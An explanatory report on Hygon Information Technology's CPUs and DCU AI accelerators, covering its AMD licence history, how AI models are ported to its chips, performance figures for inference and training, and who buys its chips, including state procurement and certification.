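# Hygon's role in supplying AI computing power and running AI models in China

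## What is Hygon, and what AI hardware does it sell?

Hygon Information Technology (海光信息) is a Chinese company that designs processors for servers and workstations. Its two product lines are CPUs, which run the same software as Intel and AMD server chips, and DCUs, which are accelerators for the parallel arithmetic used in AI models and scientific simulation. US export controls restrict which AI chips Nvidia, the market leader, may sell in China, and the DCU is one of several domestic alternatives, along with chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

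Hygon was founded in Tianjin in October 2014 as Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment and now has its head office in Beijing. Its shares have traded since August 2022 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, where its initial offering raised 10.6 billion yuan. Hygon has no chip factory. According to its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告*, its engineers specify, design and verify each chip, then hand the layout to contractors, who make the wafers and package and test the finished parts. Of its 3,333 employees at the end of that year, 2,766 worked in research and development.

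Hygon's largest shareholder is Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Hygon's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its half-year report, puts Sugon's stake at 27.96 per cent. A Tianjin investment partnership holds 10.81 per cent, and three state-owned investment companies from Chengdu together hold 17 per cent. Sugon is also a business partner, and the two companies planned a merger in 2025 but later called it off.

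### The AMD licence

Most server software is available for x86, the instruction set that Intel created and that AMD also has the right to use. Other firms need a licence or a partner that has one, and Hygon partnered with AMD. In 2016 the two companies set up two joint ventures in Chengdu. AMD held 51 per cent of the first, which owned the licensed designs and ordered the chips from a manufacturer. Hygon held 70 per cent of the second, which completed the designs and sold the chips only in China. AMD was to receive 293 million dollars for the licence.

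Hygon licensed AMD's first Zen processor core. The resulting chip, the 2018 Dhyana, differed so little from AMD's Epyc server processor that Linux needed fewer than 200 lines of new code to support it. The most visible change was in encryption, where Hygon replaced the usual international algorithms with Chinese national ones. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in June 2019 that the agreement did not cover later cores. The agreement concerned x86 CPUs, and Hygon did not start designing its first DCU until 2018.

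On 24 June 2019 the US Commerce Department added Hygon, its two joint ventures and Sugon to the Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending controlled US technology to listed organisations without a licence. The department said the companies were acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. It cited Chinese work on exascale supercomputers and Sugon's public acknowledgement that its machines had military uses.

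Hygon could still use the technology AMD had already handed over, and it has since released more generations of CPUs. *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026), an article on the hardware site Wccftech, describes the next one as a 128-core chip that runs four threads on each core, does at least 15 per cent more work per clock cycle than its predecessor, and adds instructions for the short number formats that AI uses. Hygon claims that the chip, which is not yet on the market, will rival Intel's Xeon 6.

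Hygon's use of the x86 instruction set matters commercially because of Xinchuang, China's programme for replacing foreign information technology with domestic products in government and key industries. An agency or bank that replaces an Intel server with a Hygon one can mostly keep its operating system, database and applications. If it switched to a domestic chip with another instruction set, it would have to find or commission new versions.

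### What the CPU and the DCU each do

An AI server contains both kinds of chip. The CPU runs the operating system, fetches data from disk and network, prepares it and assigns work to the accelerators. The accelerators, often four or eight to a server, multiply large tables of numbers, which makes up most of an AI model's computation. A CPU can do this multiplication too, but far more slowly, because it has tens of powerful cores while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units.

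AI computation consists of training and inference. Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the trained model to answer requests. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators working in sync for weeks, so the links between chips matter as much as the chips themselves. Inference can run on a few cards, and its speed often depends more on how fast a chip can read the parameters from memory than on how fast it can do arithmetic.

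Hygon markets the DCU for both, and for scientific computing. Its CPUs are sold as the 3000 series (workstations and industrial equipment), the 5000 series (ordinary servers) and the 7000 series (high-end servers), and all its DCUs belong to an 8000 series. In September 2025 Hygon opened HSL, the protocol its CPUs use to exchange data with accelerators, so that other chip designers can connect their products to Hygon CPUs. An AI server with a Hygon CPU may therefore use another company's accelerators, so Hygon's sales for AI servers don't necessarily include DCUs.

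### Moving a model from Nvidia to the DCU

Programmers first wrote most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a rival chip is useful only to the extent that this software can run on it. Hygon addresses this by building the DCU as a GPGPU (a graphics-type processor for general computation), like Nvidia's AI chips, and giving it a programming interface close to CUDA.

When a model multiplies two matrices, its own code, usually in Python, calls the operation by name and is mostly not specific to any chip. A framework such as PyTorch then selects a routine that suits the hardware, which on an Nvidia machine is a CUDA routine. AMD, which like Hygon needed an alternative to CUDA, wrote an open one called ROCm. Its programming interface, HIP, follows CUDA's structure and most of its function names, so PyTorch and many other packages already have a ROCm version. Hygon's DCU Toolkit,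 or DTK, offers the same HIP interface, so Hygon can start from that version instead of writing a new one. DTK's compiler then turns the routine into instructions for the DCU. The chip executes them as the original programmer intended, running many threads at once in blocks, with a small fast memory shared by the threads in each block.

Hygon calls this environment "CUDA-like" (类CUDA) and advertises that software is easy to move to it. *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes moving FBPIC, a plasma physics program, from Nvidia chips to a DCU. Like an AI model, FBPIC has a Python layer on top of small programs that run on the chip (kernels). The Python layer and the users' input scripts needed almost no changes. The kernels used Numba, a tool that compiles Python for Nvidia chips and whose ROCm version is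 no longer maintained, so the team rewrote the performance-critical ones in C++, using only features that CUDA and HIP share. The new version's results agreed closely with the original's.

Code that ran correctly on the DCU still needed tuning to run fast. The DCU schedules threads in groups of 64, as AMD's data-centre chips do, while Nvidia's use groups of 32. When Fan and colleagues changed only the size and shape of the thread blocks, the time per simulation step on the DCU fell by 24 per cent, from 149 to 113 milliseconds.

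The effort saved therefore varies by model. A model made of standard operations is easy to move, because Hygon has already done the work in DTK and the framework. A model with hand-written kernels for Nvidia hardware needs at least recompiling, and any part that relies on an Nvidia-only tool needs a rewrite. Software adapted for one generation of DCU can also need further work to run on another. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) describes moving a DeepSeek model to an older Hygon card, starting from serving software that the manufacturer had adapted for a newer one.

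Huawei took a different approach with its Ascend accelerators. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the Ascend 910 as two dies, each with 24 cores for matrix work and 48 separate cores for element-by-element work. Programmers use it through Huawei's own software, CANN. Model code written entirely in PyTorch can still be moved to Ascend because Huawei maintains an adapter, but a CUDA kernel has no close equivalent, so someone has to divide its work again between the two types of core. Cambricon, a Beijing designer of AI chips, also has its own architecture and its own toolkit, Neuware.

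Huawei and Cambricon can design their hardware and software solely for AI, but they have to persuade developers to learn a new system. Developers have much less to learn with Hygon, but the company has to keep up with interfaces that Nvidia and AMD define and can change.

### The DCU generations

Hygon expands DCU as "Deep-learning Computing Unit", though others use "Deep Computing Unit". It numbers its DCU generations under the name Shensuan (深算, roughly "deep computing"). By the end of 2025, the third generation was on the market and the fourth was in development. Researchers who use the hardware refer instead to specific cards, chiefly the K100 AI and the BW1000. The K100 AI very probably belongs to the second generation and the newer BW1000 to the third.

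The fullest figures for the older card come from the JuZhou Team's *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small image generator that the team trained on 224 of these cards. The report lists 64 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 896 GB per second and a speed of 196 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) in FP16 and BF16, the 16-bit number formats used for most AI training. It calls the card "Hygon DCU K100" in one place and "Sugon K100" in others; this is most likely the card that others call the K100 AI. The report gives the memory type as HBM3, a recent form of the fast stacked memory (HBM) that AI accelerators use, but this looks wrong because 896 GB per second is very low for 64 GB of HBM3. That bandwidth is exactly what a 512-bit connection to GDDR6, the cheaper memory used in graphics cards, would deliver at a common speed.

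Fan and colleagues report that the BW1000 has 64 GB of HBM2e, an earlier kind of stacked memory, and twice the bandwidth, at 1.8 TB per second. They put its peak speed at 30 TFLOPS in FP64, the 64-bit format used for physical simulation. They do not give its 16-bit speed, the figure an AI buyer would want first.

| Chip | Memory | Peak memory bandwidth | Software | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
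| Hygon K100 AI | 64 GB | 0.9 TB/s | DTK | *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* |
| Hygon BW1000 | 64 GB | 1.8 TB/s | DTK | Fan and colleagues |
| Nvidia A800 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | CUDA | *SMC-AI* |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (two dies) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | CANN | *SMC-AI* |

The Nvidia and Huawei rows come from *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on atomic simulation that used both chips. Nvidia adapted the A800 from its 2020 A100 design for China under an earlier round of US rules. The BW1000 has close to the A800's bandwidth and a fifth less memory. It has half the Ascend's memory and little more than half its bandwidth. A model with 70 billion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 140 GB, so inference requires at least three BW1000s or two Ascend 910s, before any allowance for working data.

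A newer Nvidia chip, the H100 NVL, is well ahead of the K100 AI. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) lists the H100 NVL at 835 TFLOPS in BF16, with 3.9 TB per second of memory bandwidth. The K100 AI has a little under a quarter of each, so by these figures four of them roughly equal one H100 NVL. In practice, four linked cards do less than four times the work of one, because they lose time exchanging data.

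All of these figures are theoretical peaks, and the DCU's physics results suggest treating them with some care. Fan and colleagues ran their rewritten program on one BW1000 and on one Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. The BW1000 has over four times the V100's FP64 peak and twice its bandwidth. On the largest problem, it took 112 milliseconds per step, compared with 164 for the V100. On the smallest, the two were almost level, at 50 and 52 milliseconds. Most of the BW1000's theoretical advantage was therefore not reflected in the running times. The team cautions that the two chips differ in architecture and that the times compare whole platforms. The results from one program also cannot establish how an AI model would perform.

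Much less information is available about Hygon's latest products. In August 2026, the cloud company UCloud began offering servers with Hygon's "Tianxi series" accelerators, reportedly the first large public-cloud deployment of that line. TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026) doesn't give the accelerators' memory size, number formats or speed, and neither company disclosed how many chips were involved. It is unclear whether Tianxi is a new generation or a new brand for an existing one.

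By June 2026, Hygon had announced another DCU as one of six planned chips. In *Hygon Lays Out Ground-Breaking Plans For China's Domestic Tech Market*, Mujtaba lists HBM memory, fast links between chips and support for FP64, FP16 and BF16, but again gives no capacity or speed. He expects production to begin in 2026 or 2027. The chip may be the fourth Shensuan generation, or Tianxi under another name. The only indication of its performance is Hygon's own comparison with Nvidia's A100.

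## What does Hygon's support for DeepSeek and other models amount to?

Since early 2025, Hygon has announced that one Chinese AI model after another runs on its DCUs. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, and several of its Chinese competitors publish their models' parameters (the weights), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. Engineers usually have to change the software between a new model and a chip before the model runs well. Chipmakers call this work adaptation, and it is what Hygon's announcements are about. An announcement does not mean that DeepSeek runs its own service on Hygon chips or trained the model on them.

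### The announcements

Soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became hugely popular in January 2025, Hygon adapted three of the company's models for its chips. These were V3 (a general language model), R1 (which reasons step by step before it answers) and Janus-Pro (which interprets and generates images). Laoyaoba, a Chinese semiconductor news site, reported that users could download all three from Hygon's developer site. *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek Chatbot* (Zheng, 2025) reports that Huawei's Ascend, MetaX, Biren and Loongson had all declared their chips compatible with DeepSeek's models by 13 February. Anue, a Taiwanese financial news site, counted more than 15 Chinese chipmakers that had done so, including Hygon, and noted that AMD and Nvidia had moved faster than most.

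DeepSeek next released V3.2-Exp, on 29 September 2025. This experimental model saves computation on long texts by attending to only part of the preceding text. This time Hygon announced "Day 0" adaptation, meaning that its software was ready on the day of release. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* (2025) reports that Hygon promised "zero-wait" deployment, while Huawei and Cambricon released code for their own chips.

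DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads as ready to run V4 that day, and Baidu's Kunlunxin, Alibaba's T-Head, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX as ready for Flash. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads specified that they supported both sizes. Hygon's reported statement mentions deep optimisation and ready-to-use solutions but doesn't specify which sizes it supported.

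DeepSeek itself said that V4 already ran on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). It also warned that V4's throughput would remain limited until Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in quantity, Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

On the same day, Tencent (2026) released Hy3 preview, a language model that uses 21 billion of its 295 billion parameters per token. Hygon adapted the model to its third-generation DCU, according to PulseAugur's *Hygon DCU completes deep adaptation with Tencent's new 295B parameter model*, a machine-written summary of an item from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Again, Hygon's chips were not the only ones that could run the model. *Hy3-preview*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving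 models to users, describes a tested set-up on one 16-chip Ascend server.

In its 2025 annual report, Hygon claims to have adapted 365 mainstream models and to cover 99 per cent of the world's models that are not closed. It doesn't explain the percentage, which can't be based on a simple count because public repositories hold far more than 365 open models. Hygon may be counting model families or weighting models by use. Its examples are DeepSeek, Qwen3, ChatGPT, Hunyuan and Zhipu. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chat service, and OpenAI does not publish the main models behind it. Hygon may mean gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, but the report does not specify a model.

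### What adaptation involves

The first step is to load the weights. The serving program has to support the developer's layout, and the weights have to fit in the cards' memory. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, faced this problem when it used FlagOS, its open software for running models on different chips, to move V4-Flash to Hygon's chips and at least seven other makes. DeepSeek supplies the weights in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats, which many chips cannot calculate with. Huanqiu's *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配 ,AI 算力适配获新突破* describes how BAAI converted them to BF16, a 16-bit format. At two bytes each, the model's 284 billion parameters take up 568 GB, which requires nine 64 GB cards even before allowing for working data. A common AI server holds eight cards, so BAAI also had to find a new way to divide the model among them. It also released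 an 8-bit version, which needs half the memory.

Engineers then look for operations that the chip's software lacks. The standard version of vLLM initially ran V3.2-Exp only on Nvidia's two latest chip families, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, so Hygon, Huawei and Cambricon each had to supply their own support for the model. Older Nvidia chips can need software fixes too. The A800 cannot do arithmetic in the 8-bit format that V4-Flash uses, and one public version of the software worked around this by converting whole tables of numbers to a larger format before multiplying them. With long texts, the converted tables filled the memory and the program crashed. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* describes a new routine that avoids this by converting one small tile at a time and using it immediately.

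A replacement routine can run without an error message and still return slightly wrong numbers. Chips round differently and add numbers in a different order, and small deviations can grow through dozens of layers. Engineers therefore compare intermediate results with those of a trusted version, then run standard tests on the whole model. BAAI published a comparison of test scores for the full release of Tencent's Hy3. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model scored 63.78 per cent on Hygon chips and 66.16 per cent on Nvidia chips, according to FlagOS. The gap is about five questions, which chance could easily produce. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the scores were 94.2 and 94.6, and on a third test the Hygon version scored slightly higher. These results are good evidence that a large current model gives sound answers on DCUs.

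The last job is making the model run faster, which can continue for months. Engineers measure which steps take the most time, merge operations that would otherwise read the same data twice, and reorganise how data moves between cards. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days in tests of the larger V4 model, in a comparison that includes Huawei, Nvidia and AMD hardware. A model that is ready on Day 0 may therefore be far too slow to be worth using. Hygon was still working on deeper optimisation when it declared Day 0 adaptation of GLM-5.1, a model from the Beijing developer Zhipu, on 8 April 2026 (GMT8 Press, *Sea Light DCU completes Day-0 adaptation of flagship model GLM-5.1*, 2026).

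### Do DeepSeek models run directly on the DCU?

When Hygon announced support for Janus-Pro, it said that DeepSeek models can run directly on the DCU because the chip is a GPGPU. Laoyaoba reported that little adaptation was needed and that the team mainly checked accuracy and tuned performance. In late 2025, Hygon similarly told Zhang (2025) that customers could move applications to the DCU without rewriting code.

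The claim is plausible for models made of standard operations, but it fits V4-Flash less well. The *Co-Adaptation* study, mostly from Pazhou Laboratory in Guangzhou, had to rework the serving program, SGLang, for the older K100 AI even though the manufacturer had already adapted it for the BW1000. Hygon also said that it went beyond checking and tuning when it adapted GLM-5, an earlier model from Zhipu, and that its engineers worked with Zhipu to optimise the underlying operations.

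Customers may well be able to run a model without rewriting anything, provided that Hygon has adapted it for their particular card. But that work soon goes out of date. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash has a different internal structure from V4, with its layers split into two halves and a separate memory of 196 billion parameters, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Hygon therefore has to redo much of the adaptation for the newer model.

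### What the announcements leave out

As reported in the press, Hygon's announcements contain almost no measurements. For GLM-5, it promised what GMT8 Press' *Hai Guang Information's DCU completes the first launch synchronous adaptation* (2026) calls "high throughput and low latency", without a figure for either. A buyer would want to know how many cards the model needs, how fast each user receives an answer, and how many users the system can serve at that speed. These depend on one another, because the same cards can serve a few users quickly or many slowly. The cost per token depends on the total output and the price of the hardware, so a buyer cannot calculate it just from knowing that the model runs.

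Rivals have sometimes disclosed more than Hygon. When Cambricon announced its support for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it published source code and a guide that specified four servers with eight cards each (Elecfans, *寒武纪成功适配DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp模型*, 2025). For Huawei's chips, vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* explains how to install the model, which servers it needs (one with eight 64 GB cards is enough for an 8-bit version), and how to test its accuracy and speed.

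BAAI's Hy3 package gives comparable instructions for Hygon. It includes commands to run the model on 16 accelerators across two servers, but no speed measurements. The commands seem meant to get the model running reliably, since they turn off InfiniBand, a fast network between servers, and limit requests to half the length that Hy3 can handle. Hugging Face, which hosts the package, showed 14 downloads in a month, although the instructions send users elsewhere for the weights.

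### DeepSeek V4 Flash on the K100 AI

The Pazhou study reports speeds for one model on one card, which the announcements do not. The team built MetaInfer, an AI agent based on a language model, to do the porting instead of doing it by hand. MetaInfer reads the serving software, edits it, runs it and learns from the errors.

MetaInfer keeps a map of every operation the model requires and every routine that might perform it on the chip, and marks each routine as untested, working, blocked or too slow. The agent first looks for one working routine for each operation so the model runs correctly. It then measures the whole service and replaces the slowest parts. It tries changes on a single card before moving to several, and keeps a faster routine only if the whole service improves and the answers remain correct. The rules forbid it to change the weights or the model's mathematics, because that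 would be an easy way to gain speed by lowering quality.

The results compare the first version that served the model correctly with the final version. "Context" is the length of the text the model must take into account. The last row for each workload gives the delay between tokens as a speed.

| Workload | Measure | First working version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128k context, one user | Wait for first token | 187 s | 140 s |
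| | Time per output token | 112.70 ms | 42.57 ms |
| | Tokens per second | 8.9 | 23.5 |
| 32k context, eight users | Wait for first token | 268 s | 204 s |
| | Time per output token | 195.96 ms | 108.56 ms |
| | Tokens per second, each user | 5.1 | 9.2 |

At 42.57 milliseconds per token, the system produces 23.5 tokens per second (1,000 ÷ 42.57). With eight users, each receives 9.2 tokens per second, for a total of about 74. Both 23.5 and 9.2 tokens per second are faster than most people read.

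The wait before the answer begins is a bigger problem. A single user who submits a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, waits two minutes and 20 seconds for the first word. An answer of 500 tokens then takes another 21 seconds. With eight users and shorter texts, the wait is almost three and a half minutes. Such waits might be acceptable for processing documents overnight, but hardly for a chatbot that has to read long files. The team published no results on this card for short questions, which should have a much shorter wait.

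NVIDIA reports over 150 tokens per second for each user of V4-Pro on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 of its recent chips. That is more than six times the K100 AI's best result with V4-Flash, even though Pro uses nearly four times as many parameters per token. The set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison, and the K100 AI is not Hygon's newest card. A comparison with the A800 would be more useful. The Pazhou team also ran V4-Flash on that chip, but the individual timings it published are for much shorter texts. The team didn't report how many K100 AI cards it used, so readers can't calculate the speed or cost per card.

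The final version answered 131 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, or 66.2 per cent. DeepSeek's published results for the same model, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* reproduces, are 71.2 per cent with step-by-step reasoning off and 87.4 or 88.1 per cent with it on. The Pazhou team did not record which mode it used. The DCU version fell short by about ten questions if reasoning was off, which may be partly chance, but by more than 20 percentage points if it was on, which would mean something had gone badly wrong.

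The other score makes the first explanation more likely. The DCU version scored 95.53 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a model with serious numerical faults would probably not do so well. DeepSeek's own figure, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, is 90.8 per cent, but that is for the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant. The older V3.2-Exp scored about 96 per cent.

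### Training on DCUs

All the evidence so far concerns inference. Training requires more of a chip's software because, after each calculation, the system has to work backwards through the model to compute gradients, which show how each parameter should change. A routine that works for inference may have no version for this backward step.

The team behind JuZhou 1.0, the small image generator, ran into this problem on the K100 AI. According to *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, several operations in the software supplied with the cards gave inaccurate results or had no backward version. The team patched them with help from engineers at Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, then checked the gradients through the whole model. It also had to update the supplied version of PyTorch to work with current libraries and rewrite some of the slower operations for the chip.

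The other difficulty was communication. The team used 224 cards in 56 servers, and each card held a complete copy of the model and processed its own share of the images. After every step, all the cards had to combine their gradients before any could continue, which took a good deal of time with so many servers. The team reduced the delay by using InfiniBand, which moves data between servers using little CPU time. The team also processed the captions and compressed the images in advance so that the cards did not have to repeat this work during training.

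The cards completed 180,000 steps of main training, and 160 of them then ran 10,000 more to produce a version that draws an image in four passes instead of 28. The 28-pass model scored 0.70 on GenEval, which tests how well images match their descriptions, while the much larger SDXL scored 0.55. This shows that DCUs can train a modern image model, but not how efficiently, because the team did not publish the training time or the share of the cards' peak speed that it achieved.

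Leading language models are far larger than JuZhou and take many more chips to train. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. Meituan used more than 50,000 of them and over 35 trillion tokens of text, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. LongCat-2.0 is about 4,000 times as large as JuZhou, which has 0.387 billion parameters, and needed over 200 times as many chips.

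The difference affects how the chips have to work together. JuZhou's weights take up less than 1 GB in a 16-bit format, so every card could hold a full copy. LongCat-2.0's would take up 3.2 TB, enough to fill 50 cards of 64 GB before training begins. Such a model has to be split across many cards, which exchange data throughout each training step as well as at the end of it. With tens of thousands of chips, some fail during the run, and training has to resume without losing much work. The JuZhou project did not test DCUs on training a split model and barely tested them on recovering from failures.

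Hygon claims in its annual report that its chips support the training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but gives no example. No developer is publicly known to have trained a leading language model on DCUs. Meituan has not named the supplier of the chips it used to train its 1.6T-parameter model. Many believe they were Huawei's Ascend 910C, but according to xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, outsiders inferred this from technical clues. Meituan calls the chips "AI ASICs", a term that usually means processors designed for AI alone, which would describe an Ascend better than a general-purpose design like the DCU.

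## Who buys Hygon's chips, and how much depends on the state?

Hygon's main customers are server makers, which sell machines containing its chips to government agencies, banks, telecom operators, computing centres and internet companies. Hygon's accounts contain sales figures for its five largest customers but not for these end users.

### From Hygon to the user

In its 2025 annual report, Hygon puts direct sales at 13.7 billion yuan and sales through distributors at 0.6 billion, all of them in China. For a direct sale, Hygon bids in a tender or negotiates with the customer, who then places orders under a contract. Hygon also helps the customer design and debug its machines. It usually plans production six months ahead and stocks up on wafers before orders arrive. Distributor sales fell 55 per cent in 2025, partly because some customers had grown large enough to buy direct.

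Hygon also says the DCU's users include the State Taxation Administration, the General Administration of Customs, local governments, several state-owned banks, the three national telecom operators and internet companies. The telecom operators are state-owned too, so only the internet companies are mostly private. Hygon claims that DCUs are used in more than 20 industries and over 300 applications.

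The annual report gives no amounts for any of these users, in chips or in yuan, so a tax office with one eight-card server could be listed alongside one with a full data centre. The accounts also don't separate the DCU from the CPU, because Hygon reports both as "high-end processors".

Some companies outside government appear interested in Hygon's chips. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon. Their companies may still buy other chips, and the survey's sponsors expected Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei to benefit most from the move away from Nvidia.

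### How public bodies choose chips

Public purchases come largely under Xinchuang, the programme for replacing foreign information technology. To compete for many of these orders, a chip must first pass a security and reliability evaluation run by the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which publishes a list of approved products. *安可测评结果出炉，信创订单有望释放*, a broker's note by 何 and 黄 (2024), says the assessors examine both the product and its developer, including the core technology, the security safeguards and the developer's ability to sustain the product from design and manufacture to supply and after-sales service.

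Hygon's CPUs are on the list. In the results of 20 May 2024, the C86-4G received Level II, and a variant, the C86-4G-L, received Level I, the lower grade. Each generation has its own entry, so Hygon has to submit each new one.

Approval does not guarantee orders. Public buyers often divide a tender into lots and specify the type of processor for each, which keeps Intel and AMD out of some lots. In one lot of a framework agreement in Zhejiang province, the shortlisted machines included servers from Great Wall, Hikvision and Hoodblue that all use Hygon's older C86-3G CPU, so Hygon supplies the processor whichever of the three a buyer picks.

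The prices in that lot also show that a "Hygon server" isn't necessarily an AI server. Great Wall's machine cost 19,000 yuan and Hikvision's cost 12,500 yuan. The Hikvision model has room for eight accelerators but can't include them at that price, so it is an ordinary server that a buyer could expand later.

This distinction matters for banks and telecom operators, which buy large numbers of ordinary servers. 华泰研究's *2024：收入屡创新高，战略备货增加* (2025), another broker's report, describes Hygon's results in telecom and finance tenders in 2024 as stable and links them to a slowly rising share of the CPU market. Because this evidence is about CPUs, it doesn't show demand for the DCU.

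### Is the DCU on the approved lists?

AI accelerators are a recent addition to Xinchuang, which previously focused on replacing Intel and AMD CPUs and Oracle databases. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had added domestic AI chips to an official procurement list for the first time. The list was to go to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions.

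Accounts differ on which companies were on that list. Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* lists only Huawei and Cambricon. Stratfor's *China* (2025) adds "other Chinese companies" without naming them, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* refers to leading local companies "including" those two. All three rely on the same Financial Times report, so they can't establish whether Hygon was included.

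On 26 May 2026, the evaluation centre and a sister agency for state secrecy published their first results for AI chips. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li, 2026) reports that nine chips from seven makers passed, including Hygon's DCU-3G. The name follows the pattern of Hygon's CPUs and very probably means the third generation of the DCU. The other makers are Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. The certification lasts three years.

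DIGITIMES (2026) reports that all nine chips received Level I, so the DCU has the same grade as Huawei's Ascend 910. Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Enflame are missing from the results, but their chips did not necessarily fail. Companies can choose whether to submit a product, according to an anonymous source who spoke to the South China Morning Post and is cited by Tom's Hardware.

The result gives Hygon access to public buyers but doesn't guarantee orders. An agency that wants a certified accelerator can choose among seven suppliers, and Huawei sells far more AI chips than Hygon. Hygon gains a greater advantage over Nvidia, which can now lose a public contract even if no rival beats it on price or speed.

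### Computing centres and clouds

Many Chinese organisations own no accelerators and instead rent time on them at computing centres, which are shared data centres that often have government backing. Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, builds the machines for some of these centres.

The largest recent example is a cluster of 60,000 accelerators in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Sugon brought it into operation in April 2026 at the core node of a national network of supercomputing centres. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes it as the largest in China for "AI for science", the use of AI models in research such as drug discovery. The cluster had 30,000 accelerators two months earlier, according to Chik, a South China Morning Post reporter citing the state broadcaster CCTV.

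These cards are probably DCUs, though this has not been established. Chik reports that Sugon produced them but does not settle who designed their chips. The JuZhou team used both companies' names for the same card, so a "Sugon" card can contain a Hygon chip. Researchers in Zhengzhou also have access to DCUs. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work at the city's National Supercomputing Center, used them for plasma simulations, but those chips may not be part of the new cluster.

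Their experiments show why the number of cards is a poor measure of a cluster's performance. On a problem of fixed size, four DCUs were only 1.88 times as fast as one. When the team enlarged the problem in proportion to the number of DCUs, four did 2.72 times the work of one, or 68 per cent of the ideal. Much of the loss came from servers exchanging data and waiting for one another. AI programs also lose performance this way, but they exchange data in different patterns and may lose more or less.

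Sugon's scaleX design is meant to reduce such losses by packing more accelerators into each tightly linked unit. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* describes 16 units of 640 cards each, or 10,240 in total, with a combined speed of over 5 EFLOPS (5 billion billion operations per second). That is about 490 TFLOPS per card, two and a half times the 16-bit speed of the K100 AI. However, the scaleX figure may be for a shorter number format, in which chips run faster, and that could explain much of the difference. It is also hard to infer much about Hygon's sales from the design without knowing that the cards are DCUs.

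UCloud has offered public-cloud servers with Hygon's Tianxi accelerators since August 2026, which is a better documented case of commercial use. A business can rent one briefly to try the chips, without buying hardware or applying to a government-backed centre. TechNode reports that UCloud and Hygon have not specified which services the servers support. Public bodies can also rent from a commercial cloud, so even complete UCloud sales figures would not measure private demand exactly.

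### One customer bought more than half

Hygon's five largest customers accounted for 90.28 per cent of its sales in 2025. The largest alone accounted for 56.68 per cent.

| Customer | Sales in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of total sales | Related party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 8.15 | 56.68% | Yes |
| Second | 2.02 | 14.04% | No |
| Third | 1.22 | 8.46% | No |
| Fourth | 0.88 | 6.13% | No |
| Fifth | 0.71 | 4.96% | No |

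Hygon does not name any of these customers. The second and fifth largest are server makers that used to buy through distributors. The largest is a related party, meaning it has ties to Hygon through ownership or control. Hygon attributes the jump in this customer's purchases to a "special project" but does not explain what the project is or whether it uses CPUs, DCUs or both.

The notes to the accounts list sales of 8.14 billion yuan to "Company A" and the companies it controls, plus 9 million yuan of goods that reached the same group through distributors. Together these exactly match the total for the largest customer. Hygon describes Company A as a company that the controller of a major shareholder either controls or serves as a director of.

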